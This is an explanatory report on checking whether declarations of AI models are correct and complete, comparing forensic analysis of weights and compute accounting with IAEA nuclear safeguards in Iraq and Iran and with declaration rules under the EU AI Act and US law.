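# Correct and complete declarations of AI models: what forensic analysis of weights can verify

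## What it means for a declaration of AI models to be correct or complete

A declaration of AI models is a formal list of the models a state or company has trained, with certain facts about each, such as its training data and the computing power used to train it. A treaty might require governments to provide such a list, and a national law might require one from developers. The state or company that makes the list is the declarant. The body that checks it is the verifier, which could be a regulator, a rival government or an international agency.

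A declaration of AI models is correct if every statement in it is true, and complete if it lists every model the rules require. Suppose a developer has trained four models that it must declare. If it describes three of them truthfully and leaves out the fourth, its declaration is correct but incomplete. A developer that lists all four but gives a false figure for one has made a complete but incorrect declaration.

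The terms "correct" and "complete" come from nuclear inspection. Teaching slides from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) link correctness to assurance that a state has not diverted the nuclear material it declared, and completeness to assurance that it has no undeclared material. Goldschmidt and Dalton explained in *Good News From Iraq* (2012) that the agency's standard practice let inspectors assess only correctness until Iraq's hidden weapons programme came to light in 1991. The agency's member states later approved the Additional Protocol so that inspectors could assess completeness too.

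### Weights, compute and descent

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that determine what the model does with an input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a neural network, which training adjusts repeatedly as the model makes mistakes. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A verifier with a file of weights can count them but cannot read the training compute directly from the file, because compute also depends on how much data the developer ran through the model.

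Laws use training compute to decide which companies must report to the authorities. Under the EU AI Act, a company whose general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train must notify the European Commission. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, distinguishes two ways of evading that duty. A company can under-report, for example by declaring 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model that took 2 × 10²⁵, or it can fail to declare the training run at all. In the remedies the study discusses, a regulator checks for under-reporting by comparing several estimates of the same run for disagreement, and looks for undeclared runs by finding out who owns or rents enough chips to have trained a large model.

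A developer usually trains a base model on a very large body of data and then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on additional data to suit some purpose. The fine-tuned model's weights descend from those of the base model, and this descent is called lineage. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) distinguishes three degrees of relation that an examiner might try to tell apart from weights, without training data or documents: models that different parties trained independently, models from one series that share a design and a training process but differ in size, and models that diverged from one common base.

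In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" model. The student can come to behave much like the teacher without inheriting any of its weights. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) shows that a test of the weights, without any training data, can in at least some cases distinguish a model's fine-tuned, compressed or otherwise altered descendants from distilled students and independently trained models. A verifier needs access to the weights to use the test, which works only on models of compatible design and cannot establish which of two related models came first.

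Forensic analysis uses a finished model's weights or outputs to infer how the model was made. The alternative is to monitor the process as it happens, through records, sensors or witnesses. Forensic analysis can begin after the model has been made, but the examiner needs access to its weights or outputs.

### Which models a verifier can get hold of

That drawback affects some models more than others. Declared models are the easiest case, because the declarant has admitted that they exist and the rules can require it to produce them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that declarations include the weights, along with training data, usage data and training code. Because these are among a developer's most valuable secrets, the verifier would run its tests inside secured computers that release very little information, at minimum only a finding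 of compliance or non-compliance.

Some undeclared models are still released. A developer may have overlooked a model, believed that the rules did not cover it, or released it through another company. The verifier can examine such a model without the declarant's help, but how much it can obtain depends on the form of release. If the weights are public, it can download them and apply any test. If the developer offers the model only through a website or a programming interface, the verifier can obtain the model's answers but not its weights. Baker and colleagues point out that a dishonest developer might recognise the verifier's questions and serve special replies, and that a model's behaviour may not be enough to establish its training history.

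Some undeclared models are also unreleased, meaning that the developer keeps or uses them internally and does not offer them to outsiders. In the example, D would be one of these if it ran only on the developer's own machines. Developers commonly have unreleased models. In 2025 an unreleased experimental OpenAI model solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad at gold-medal level, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes public knowledge of internally deployed systems as particularly limited. Keeping a model private breaks no rule unless some rule required the developer to declare it. However, a check of only publicly available models would miss it, and Baker and colleagues list large disinformation operations, cyberattacks and unsafe research as uses that such a check would miss.

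The weights of the strongest models are not public either. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) counts Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies that favour keeping frontier models closed. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that since January 2026 the best models with downloadable weights had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on a general capability index that the research group Epoch AI maintains. They add that the real gap is probably wider whenever closed labs have better models that they have not released. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the lag in cyber capabilities was six to seven months in October 2026. So for the models that an agreement would most likely cover, the verifier often examines only what the declarant gives it.

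### Why true entries do not make a full list

Correctness and completeness differ in logic as well as in practical difficulty. A declaration is correct if everything the declarant stated about the listed models is true. It is complete if it lists every model that the rules required the declarant to list, which means that no such model exists outside the list.

Correctness is therefore a claim about a known, finite set of models. The verifier can check them all, one at a time, if its tests are good enough. Completeness is a claim that no undeclared model exists anywhere. Finding one, such as D, would refute it, but no amount of work on A, B and C can establish it unless something about them depends on whether D exists.

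Bayes' rule makes the same point in terms of evidence. After the listed models pass inspection, the odds that the developer is hiding something are

odds before the inspection × P(pass | hiding something) / P(pass | hiding nothing).

A developer that takes any care in hiding D will describe A, B and C as truthfully as an honest developer would. The two probabilities are then equal, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. A clean result is therefore almost no evidence against deliberate omission, though it is weak evidence against accidental omission, since a developer with poor records might both forget some models and misdescribe others.

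Accountants have long faced this problem. *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, warns that an auditor cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. It is issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies. Even if an auditor checked every recorded debt with the customer who owes it, the auditor would learn nothing about debts the company never recorded. The auditor can instead sample from another source that includes the omitted items. To find unrecorded sales, for example, an auditor can check whether each consignment in the shipping documents has a matching sale in the accounts.

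Whether AI has anything like shipping documents is a practical question, and the obvious candidate is hardware. Chips do their work whether or not anyone records it, so compute accounting compares the computing work they did with the work that their declared uses would require.

### Four subgoals for a verifier

Baker and colleagues based their scheme on the IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations. They adapted it for AI into four subgoals, two for declared uses of computing power and two for undeclared ones. The scheme covers large-scale use, meaning the work that thousands of high-end AI chips can do over several months. The developer from the example could defeat each subgoal in a different way.

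| Subgoal | What the verifier must establish | How the developer could break it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | Declared uses of compute took place as described | It declares 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for model A, which took 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 1.B | Declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules demand | It describes model B truthfully, although B lacks a required approval |
| 2.A | Known computing clusters did no large-scale undeclared work | It trains D on a registered cluster during weeks that it reports as idle |
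| 2.B | No large undeclared clusters exist | It trains D in a data centre that it never registered |

According to the paper, the IAEA's "correct" became subgoal 1.A and its "complete" became all of subgoal 2. Subgoal 1.B is an addition that guards against mistaking a correct and complete declaration for evidence of compliance, since such a declaration can truthfully record a violation. For example, a developer might openly declare training data that contains prohibited biological sequences, hoping that nobody looks closely.

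The scheme rests on the deduction that if all declared large-scale uses comply with the rules, and there are no undeclared ones, then all large-scale uses comply. A gap in verifying any subgoal therefore undermines the conclusion. A developer intent on cheating will pick the subgoal the verifier covers worst, so the chance of catching it is roughly the lowest of the four subgoals' detection rates. A verifier that would detect 95 per cent of violations under three subgoals and 10 per cent under 2.B would catch a well-informed cheater about 10 per cent of the time. Baker and colleagues call this an approximation, since a violation might be costly to carry out at the weakest point, and several small violations under different subgoals could add up to a large one.

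Not every rule needs all four. If an agreement only requires a company to serve its customers a certain model, and not a cheaper substitute, the verifier needs to check just 1.A. A prohibition requires a complete declaration, because the claim "we have trained nothing above this limit" covers every model the declarant has trained.

Later technical work has tended to address part of the scheme and assume the rest. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) focuses on showing that a known cluster ran no undeclared workloads, and sets aside 1.B and 2.B. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) looks for hidden work in a cluster's electricity use. It assumes that the declared work really ran and treats verifying this as a separate problem. Both approaches are reasonable, but a verifier using either would still need something else to cover what it leaves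 out.

This framework differs from a declaration of models, however, because Baker and colleagues have declarants list their computing clusters and what they used them for, and models appear only as products of those uses. The difference is often harmless, since a large undeclared model implies a large undeclared use of chips. But suppose the developer trains D on a registered cluster and reports the work as answering customers' queries. Its list of models is then incomplete because it omits D, while its list of uses is complete but has a false entry for those weeks, a violation that falls under 1.A.

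Scale causes a second mismatch, because fine-tuning and distillation can cost very little compared with training a base model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a reported cost of about $10,000, excluding original training, for fine-tuning one capable DeepSeek model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer could make a new model from a declared one with far less computing power than the four subgoals cover. Whether the developer would have to declare the new model depends on how the rules define a model.

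The first mismatch can be useful because the line between omission and falsehood depends on what the form requires, so whoever drafts the form can move it. If every entry must name all the models whose weights or outputs went into the declared one, a developer that used D as the teacher for C must either name D or make a false statement about C. The verifier can demand to see C, which it cannot do with an undeclared D.

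That helps only if the falsehood leaves evidence that an examiner can find. An auditor looking for unrecorded sales checks the shipping documents, because they record the goods that left, whatever the company put in its books. A verifier of AI models may hold the weights of the declared models, which the declarant supplied, and those of released models, which anyone can download. The question is how far the verifier can use these weights to detect that the declarant has trained another model and withheld it.

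## How Iraq's hidden programme changed nuclear inspection

Until 1991, nuclear inspectors were in much the same position as a verifier who has only the declared models. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Each signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which requires it to report its nuclear material and allows inspectors to check the reports. "Safeguards" is the agency's term for these checks.

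The inspectors' main method was material accounting, which resembles stocktaking in a warehouse. For each facility and each period they worked out

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If the result was larger than measurement error could explain, the state might have diverted material to a weapon. But unreported uranium appeared in none of the four terms, so the account could balance while the state built up a secret stock elsewhere. Richard Hooper, who later managed the agency's reforms, explained in an article for the IAEA (2003) that inspectors worked location by location and tacitly assumed that a state's first report was complete.

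Rockwood, in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, says that inspectors routinely checked whether operators of declared facilities, particularly research reactors, were producing undeclared material. They did not look for such material elsewhere in the country. Baute (2004), in *Timeline IRAQ*, attributes this to trust, since governments then seemed convinced that treaty members would keep their pledges.

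### What Iraq declared and what it built

Iraq joined the treaty before it came into force. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) describes the facilities Iraq had declared at the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre, near Baghdad, which were mainly two research reactors, a small laboratory for making fuel, and a store. Inspectors visited twice a year. The declared areas took up little more than a quarter of the site. Newspapers had speculated for years about secret activities, but the agency had no hard information.

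During the 1980s Iraq built a weapons programme using material that these inspectors were not counting. A bomb needs concentrated uranium-235, an isotope that makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium, and enrichment raises that share. One of Iraq's enrichment methods used calutrons, machines whose huge magnets bend a beam of charged uranium atoms to separate the lighter ones from the heavier. Iraq built a calutron plant at Tarmiya and planned a duplicate on a remote plateau. It also worked on centrifuges and chemical enrichment, and it secretly produced six grams of plutonium, the other material used in bombs. A separate organisation, code-named Petrochemical 3, worked on the weapon itself.

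Iraq imported uranium for this work from Brazil, Niger and Portugal and recovered more as a by-product of making phosphate fertiliser. By 1991 it had nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. Thorne thought some commentators missed the point when they later called the calutrons obsolete because the United States had abandoned them after the 1940s. In Thorne's view, a state that doesn't mind the expense can improve an old method, and inspectors who look only for the economical one will overlook it.

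Goldschmidt and Dalton describe the weapons programme as "totally separate" from Iraq's declared civilian work. That is a fair description of the accounts, but the two were often physically close together. According to Baute, who directed the agency's Iraq office, most of the clandestine activities took place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a site inspectors had been visiting every six months. The rules for routine inspections confined them to agreed points in the declared facilities.

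### How the programme came to light

In April 1991, after the war over Kuwait, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 687, which required Iraq to declare all its nuclear-weapons material and related equipment. The resolution also gave the IAEA rights that no ordinary agreement contains, including unconditional access to people and documents. In its first declaration, on 18 April, Iraq denied having any material usable in weapons. Nine days later, it admitted to having some material and facilities that the agency hadn't known about.

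The first inspection team arrived in mid-May and soon found most of the material that had been under safeguards before the war. At the height of the bombing, Iraqi staff had moved highly enriched reactor fuel out of Tuwaitha and buried it in pits on farmland. They readily showed the inspectors where it was and helped them measure it. The visit therefore went well as a check on Iraq's pre-war accounts.

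The rest of the site was more worrying. Iraq had stripped the equipment from the suspect buildings, and in one area somebody appeared to have wrecked buildings further after the air raids and scattered debris to cover traces of earlier work. At Tarmiya the team noticed a huge electricity supply and a large number of identical distribution cabinets, neither of which suited a factory for transformers, the use Iraq had declared. (A data centre's electricity supply might give away undeclared AI training in a similar way.)

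Soon after the team left, Thorne reports, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha and taking them away. Veterans of the American calutron programme of the 1940s studied the team's pictures of Tarmiya. A second team set out to find the discs, which turned out to be calutron magnets. Guards at a military camp turned the inspectors away, and when they got in three days later, the equipment was gone. They arrived at the next camp without warning. While officials argued with them at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two others chased it by car and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with the equipment.

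On 7 July Iraq declared its three enrichment methods and the 400 tonnes of uranium. In September another team, acting on intelligence, found a progress report on the weapon design in a building in central Baghdad. Iraqi authorities held the team in a car park for days because the inspectors would not give the documents back.

Material accounting contributed almost nothing to these discoveries. The inspectors found the programme because other governments passed on intelligence, because a building did not suit its stated purpose, and because they could arrive unannounced. Baute also credits part of the success to wiping surfaces and analysing the particles collected. But the inspectors were working in a defeated country under a Security Council mandate, and Iraq still withheld information until August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, the president's son-in-law and former head of the weapons programmes,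 left the country. To pre-empt what he might reveal, Iraq handed over large quantities of documents on centrifuges and weapon design, along with details of an attempt to recover highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel, the kind of diversion accounting is meant to catch.

### From the Board's decisions to a new protocol

The agency could not expect other states to accept what Iraq had been forced to accept. Hans Blix, its director general, told its Board of Governors in December 1991 that no inspectorate could search a whole country blindly. Inspectors needed information about where to look and the right to go there.

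In September 1991 the Board and the General Conference, in which all member states sit, had already asked Blix to verify that South Africa's declaration under its new safeguards agreement was correct and complete. Inspectors reviewed the operating histories of South African facilities, compared the declared material with everything else they knew, and investigated any discrepancies. In his IAEA article, Hooper calls the process difficult and lengthy but successful, and gives much of the credit to South Africa's cooperation. He notes that such a check can require access to people and places that the state has no legal duty to provide.

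In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed that the agency had a right to ensure that all nuclear material in peaceful use was under safeguards. A year later, after samples of North Korea's declared plutonium conflicted with its account, the Board called it "essential" to assess whether the country's report was complete and demanded access to further sites. North Korea cooperated at first but became less willing as problems emerged. Ten years later the agency still could not say whether the report was complete.

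At the end of 1993 the Board had the agency's staff start Programme 93+2, a review of the whole safeguards system planned to take two years. The staff presented their measures in two parts in 1995. They could carry out the first part under existing agreements. In Rockwood's view, its most important change was that staff would use information to assess a state's nuclear programme as a whole, rather than each facility separately. The second part required states to accept new obligations. It became the Model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997.

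The Protocol is a model text because each state decides whether to conclude its own. As of 30 June 2025, 144 states had one in force and 47 states with safeguards agreements did not, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

### What the Protocol's tools can reveal

A state with a Protocol makes a much wider declaration, which covers its whole fuel cycle from uranium mines to nuclear waste, every building at its nuclear sites, related research, and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. Much of this involves no nuclear material for inspectors to count. A workshop that makes centrifuge parts may never hold any uranium, and Iraq's programme had several such sites before it had produced any enriched uranium. The information about mining also lets inspectors ask whether a state mines more uranium than its declared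 plants use.

A dishonest state can leave things out of the longer declaration too, but it then has more statements to keep consistent with one another and with what outsiders know. If Iraq had had to account for its imports in this way, a seller's record of a uranium shipment might have contradicted its declaration.

Complementary access gives inspectors the right to visit places they would not visit for accounting, including any building on a nuclear site at short notice. Baute argues that with such authority Iraq could not have carried out most of its secret work in the undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. That seems right, but Iraq might have moved the work elsewhere, as it did with the plant at Tarmiya, and inspectors would then have needed a reason to ask for a visit. Complementary access is therefore much more useful to an agency that has good information.

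Environmental sampling helps when a state has cleaned up before inspectors arrive. Inspectors wipe surfaces or collect dust, and a laboratory looks for tiny particles of uranium or plutonium, whose isotopes can indicate whether anyone enriched or otherwise processed the material. Particles may remain from work that ended years ago, whereas an account gives the amount of material in a building today. At a declared plant, particles can also show that the operator handled a type of material missing from the declaration.

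Inspections in Iran show how access and sampling work together. In 2019 and 2020, while Iran was applying the Protocol provisionally, inspectors visited three undeclared locations, at Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the Board in June 2025 that they had found man-made uranium particles at all three. By then the agency had spent years asking Iran to explain them. Particles can show that nuclear material was present, but inspectors still depend on the state's answers to establish how much there was and where it went.

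### The dispute over legal authority

States and lawyers disagree about whether the agency needed the Protocol to verify completeness. The IAEA holds that it did not. Rockwood, a lawyer at the agency from 1985 to 2013, bases the case for this view on a document that states negotiated in 1970 and 1971 as the template for every comprehensive safeguards agreement. The document gives the agency "the right and the obligation" to ensure that safeguards are applied to all of a state's nuclear material in peaceful activities. Its drafters rejected a proposal to limit inspection to the material that a state reported. The Board also asked for completeness checks in South Africa and North Korea before anyone had proposed the Protocol.

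On this view, the Protocol gave inspectors more tools. The older agreements already allowed the agency to request a special inspection at an undeclared place when a state's information was inadequate, but that is an exceptional measure. The Protocol made wider information and access routine, so inspectors could detect signs of undeclared work earlier.

The opposing view gained attention after 2012, when Russia challenged the agency's plan to extend its whole-state assessments to every country. Other states shared some of Russia's concerns about political or subjective judgements, which information would count, and whether the staff could proceed without the Board's approval. Some states went further and argued that any obligation to verify completeness comes only from an Additional Protocol. They regarded the decisions on South Africa and North Korea as specific to those countries, and pointed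 out that some of the other decisions were only chairman's summaries of a discussion. They also asked why the agency needed a Protocol if the older agreements already gave it this power. A more moderate group accepted that inspectors could follow up signs of undeclared activity but denied that they could search for such signs.

Rockwood replies that all comprehensive agreements are the same in substance, so a reading that holds for South Africa holds for every state that has one. The Board has also used chairman's summaries for decisions as serious as findings of non-compliance. She adds that inspectors are unlikely to find anything unless they look for it.

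Her argument from the text is strong, and the rejected proposal is hard for the critics to explain away. But she was one of the agency's own lawyers, and some of the history supports the critics. For twenty years the agency concentrated on declared material, and she concedes that most people then believed its authority went no further, although she calls that belief ill-founded. Inspectors also could not have had the Protocol's routine access without states' consent, whatever the older agreements obliged the agency to verify.

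This may explain why some accounts credit the Protocol with the authority itself. Goldschmidt and Dalton write that it grants inspectors the "authority and tools" to conclude that a declaration is complete. Baute says it gave them "more authority", but he goes on to describe wider information and access, and nobody disputes that the Protocol provided those. The agency's own practice adds to the confusion, because it looks for signs of undeclared activity in every state with a comprehensive agreement but draws a formal conclusion about completeness only where a Protocol is in force.

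The dispute matters most for states that have no Protocol. If the critics are right, such a state could refuse to let the agency investigate signs of undeclared material. Rockwood's example is Iran. The agency's governing bodies have kept to the broader reading. In June 2026 the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to adopt the resolution *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026). The Board called on Iran to act so that the director general could give assurances about the "correctness and completeness" of its declarations, and based that demand on Iran's safeguards agreement alone.

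### The broader conclusion

For a state with both agreements in force, the agency can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. This covers undeclared as well as declared material. It is the closest that nuclear inspection comes to finding that a declaration is complete.

Such a claim needs more evidence than a single inspection can provide. Hooper's IAEA article describes an evaluation that combines the state's declarations, inspection results, open sources such as scientific papers and satellite images, and information from third parties, including other governments. Evaluators check whether the uranium a state produces and imports matches the amount its declared programme would use, whether its purchases of specialised equipment fit that programme, and whether its research fits its stated plans. They follow up each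 serious inconsistency with the state and must resolve them all before they can reach the conclusion.

Evaluators also work backwards from a bomb to set out each state's plausible routes to weapons material, including routes through undeclared plants. The IAEA has defined a model undeclared facility, with standard processing times, so that evaluators can estimate how long each route would take. They class a route as near-term if it would take two years or less and as long-term if it would take five or more, and they put more effort into detecting the shorter ones. This effort includes fieldwork, especially complementary access, and analysis at headquarters.

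Unlike a clean check of declared items, a clean result from this process is evidence against a hidden programme, because the process had a real chance of detecting one. If, for illustration, the evaluation would expose four out of five hidden programmes and never raise a false alarm, a clean result would cut the odds of a hidden programme to a fifth of what they were. However, nobody knows the true detection rate. The agency sets targets for detecting the steps on each route, but it cannot measure its performance against programmes it never found.

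Blix acknowledged in the 1990s that no safeguards system could give absolute assurance that a state had no undeclared activities. The best-known test of a negative finding came in Iraq. In March 2003, after 247 inspections at 147 sites, the agency told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived weapons programme, though it wanted more time. The American-led survey that followed the invasion found nothing to contradict that finding. This counts in favour of inspection, but the inspectors had years of records on Iraq and far greater powers than they have elsewhere.

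States have a practical reason to want the broader conclusion, since it brings them fewer routine inspections. Spent reactor fuel contains plutonium, but a state must reprocess the fuel to extract it. If the agency is satisfied that there is no secret reprocessing plant, stolen fuel is a less urgent danger. Rockwood says that inspectors could then cut their visits to an ordinary power reactor from four a year to one. But if the agency has missed a secret plant, it will also be slower to notice stolen fuel.

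According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), which responds to the agency's report on 2025, the agency has drawn the broader conclusion for 75 states and is still evaluating another 63 that have both a comprehensive agreement and a Protocol in force. The total for 2024 was also 75. A state must continue to qualify for the conclusion. The agency was again unable to draw it for Ukraine because the war prevented inspectors from verifying some declared material, though they found nothing to suggest a weapons programme. According to the IAEA, 182 states had a comprehensive agreement in force in 2024 and 137 of them also had a Protocol, so the agency did not formally consider the broader conclusion for the other 45.

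### What Iran shows about losing access

Iran stopped applying the Protocol in 2021, but inspectors continued to check its declared material. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate over undeclared material and activities. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the agency arranged to inspect it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States later joined. More than a year later, Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that the agency still did not know exactly where the declared plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

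The agency has also lost track of material it had previously verified. Before the attacks, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent that weapons designers prefer. Grossi has said that this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them. The agency's guidelines call for inspectors to verify such material every month, but they have not seen it since June 2025. Grossi told the Board in June 2026 that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the material at the bombed sites (IAEA, 2026). Inspectors normally maintain that continuity with seals, cameras and repeated visits, so that they can rely on earlier measurements. Without it, those measurements are weak evidence of where the material is now.

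Inspectors lost access in stages. In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures for resuming inspections, and Iran then let inspectors into almost all the facilities that had escaped the bombing. It did not let them into the damaged sites or give them a report on the material there. All fieldwork stopped in February 2026, when the United States and Israel launched further strikes. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power plant around the beginning of June. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Bushehr was the only place they inspected in the quarter before the Board's November meeting.

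Each side blames the other. In November, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. Iran also worried about leaks, because the United States had offered up to $20 million for information on its programme. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from going back. The agency has proposed a gradual return.

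Iraq had a similar gap between December 1998 and November 2002, when no inspectors were in the country. Baute recalls that outsiders accepted the most pessimistic readings of vague intelligence without question, and that satellite images were useful for planning visits but could not show whether nuclear work was going on. Within three months of returning, inspectors had answered most of the concerns governments had raised.

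Iran may be harder, because the agency has to find a specific quantity of material after bombing and a long absence. If inspectors recover less than 440.9 kilograms, they will have to work out whether the rest is under rubble, the attacks dispersed it, or Iran moved it to an undeclared site.

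## Deciding which models and training runs must be declared

Iran has to account for every kilogram of its uranium, so inspectors know what they are looking for when some is missing. AI models have no comparable unit. A developer can copy a model in minutes, train it further, merge it with another or abandon it half-trained, so a rule has to settle which of the results must be declared.

A declaration can be judged complete or incomplete only against a rule that says which models must be declared. Suppose a developer has trained models A, B, C and D. It sells the first three, keeps D for its own staff, and declares only A, B and C. Its declaration is complete if the rule covers only released models, but incomplete if the rule covers every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute and D exceeds that amount.

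### Four rules and what each lets a developer leave out

| What the developer must declare | What it may lawfully leave out | What a verifier needs to notice an omission |
|---|---|---|
| Released models | Anything it keeps for internal use, however capable | A survey of the market, and a way to recognise a model under another name |
| Models above a compute threshold | Smaller models, and abandoned runs that left no model | Inside information from records, staff or inspections, or signs of heavy chip use |
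| Training runs above the threshold | Smaller runs, even if several of them built one model | Records of which chips were training, and for how long |
| All large uses of compute | Work too small to count | The location of nearly all high-end chips, and an account of what they did |

A rule that covers only released models is the easiest to check, because any model wrongly left off the list is on sale or free to download. But the list can lag well behind what the developer has. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. During that time, OpenAI could have left GPT-4 off a list of released models without breaking such a rule.

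A compute threshold for models covers different cases from a threshold for training runs. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP and a developer trains one set of weights in three separate runs of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP each. No single run has to be declared, but the model does, because its total is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer instead uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a single run and then deletes the weights, it has to declare the run but has no model to declare. Forensic analysis of weights can't help in that case, so the verifier would have to rely on logs, electricity records or accounts from people who were there.

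Requiring developers to declare all large uses of compute avoids disputes about what counts as a model, but it is the most demanding rule for everyone involved. Developers would have to account for serving customers and running experiments as well as for training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) sets out the steps for checking that known chips are not doing a large training run. The verifier first locates the chips, mainly by tracking them through the supply chain. Data centres then keep registers of what their chips did, the verifier checks the registers, and each data centre shows that its unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. Scher and Thiergart think the whole task looks difficult and that much of the technology is years from ready.

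The choice of rule also limits how an inspectorate can use its other powers. Under *Article XIII*, part of a draft treaty on advanced AI, an international agency could demand tests of models made by "declared training or post-training". That power would help the agency check A, B and C, but it would have to rely on another part of the treaty to find D.

### What American rules cover

US federal policy is closest to a rule on released models. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare analysis from October 2026, argues that it has led to one in practice. The framework's exact scope is uncertain because, as The Information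 reported in early November, the administration was refusing to disclose information about it. Still, the access period is counted back from release, so it never begins for a model that the developer does not intend to release. On that reading, D is outside the framework.

California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own frontier models internally, as Pistillo points out. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of these assessments, which gives the state some information about models that the public cannot see. But a company could describe the dangers of its internal models in general terms without giving the state a list of them that anyone could check for gaps.

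A joint statement on advances in cryptography, issued by Anthropic and OpenAI on 5 December 2026, gave a good reason to care about those gaps. The companies announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, withheld their methods, and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

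A complete list of released models would not have included these models. Outsiders learned of the discovery because the companies chose to disclose it, and a less scrupulous developer might have concealed it. A regulator with a fuller declaration would have known which models to ask about, but would not have learned of the weaknesses from it, since a declaration lists models rather than what people find with them.

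### The EU's threshold and the duties attached to it

The EU AI Act combines a compute threshold with a test of whether the developer has put the model on the market. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models and therefore poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm to, for example, public health or security. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

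The threshold may change. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) does not list a change to it among the amendments that took effect in July, but LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the Commission had a review of the threshold on its agenda for the year. Erben and colleagues recommend 10²⁶ because they think the present figure captures too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. If the threshold were raised, models between the old and new figures would lawfully drop off the list, so a verifier comparing declarations from different years would need to know which threshold applied.

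A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission expects developers to estimate total training compute before the main run starts, because they plan large runs and set aside chips in advance. The notice may therefore arrive before the model exists. If a developer fails to send one, the Commission can still designate the model and impose a fine. It has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, though CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes an approach that has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies.

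The Act also requires developers to keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested each general-purpose model they put on the market. Some openly licensed models are exempt, unless they pose systemic risk. This documentation contains far more information than the notification, but the developer only has to hand it over on request, and a regulator can't request it for D without knowing that D exists.

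### Does the Act reach models that never go on the market?

The Act often does not require a developer to declare a model that it has not placed on the EU market. It imposes these duties on a "provider", which it defines as someone who develops a general-purpose model and places it on that market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. If the developer trains D, tests it and shelves it, the developer probably has nothing to notify, even if training D took 10²⁶ FLOP.

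Using D inside the company is a harder case because, under the Commission's guidelines, "placing on the market" includes internal use that is essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affects people's rights in the Union. The guidelines also repeat a statement from the Act's recitals (the explanatory passages before the legal text) that a developer has placed its model on the market if it builds the model into its own AI system and puts that system into service. The recitals exempt some purely internal uses, but models with systemic risk do not qualify, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

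Pistillo builds on this to argue that the Act covers much internal deployment. Under the Act, putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". If the developer's staff in Paris use D through an internal coding assistant, the assistant is in service, and D is therefore on the market. Pistillo adds that any other reading would be perverse, because the Act would then regulate internal systems built on weak, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones.

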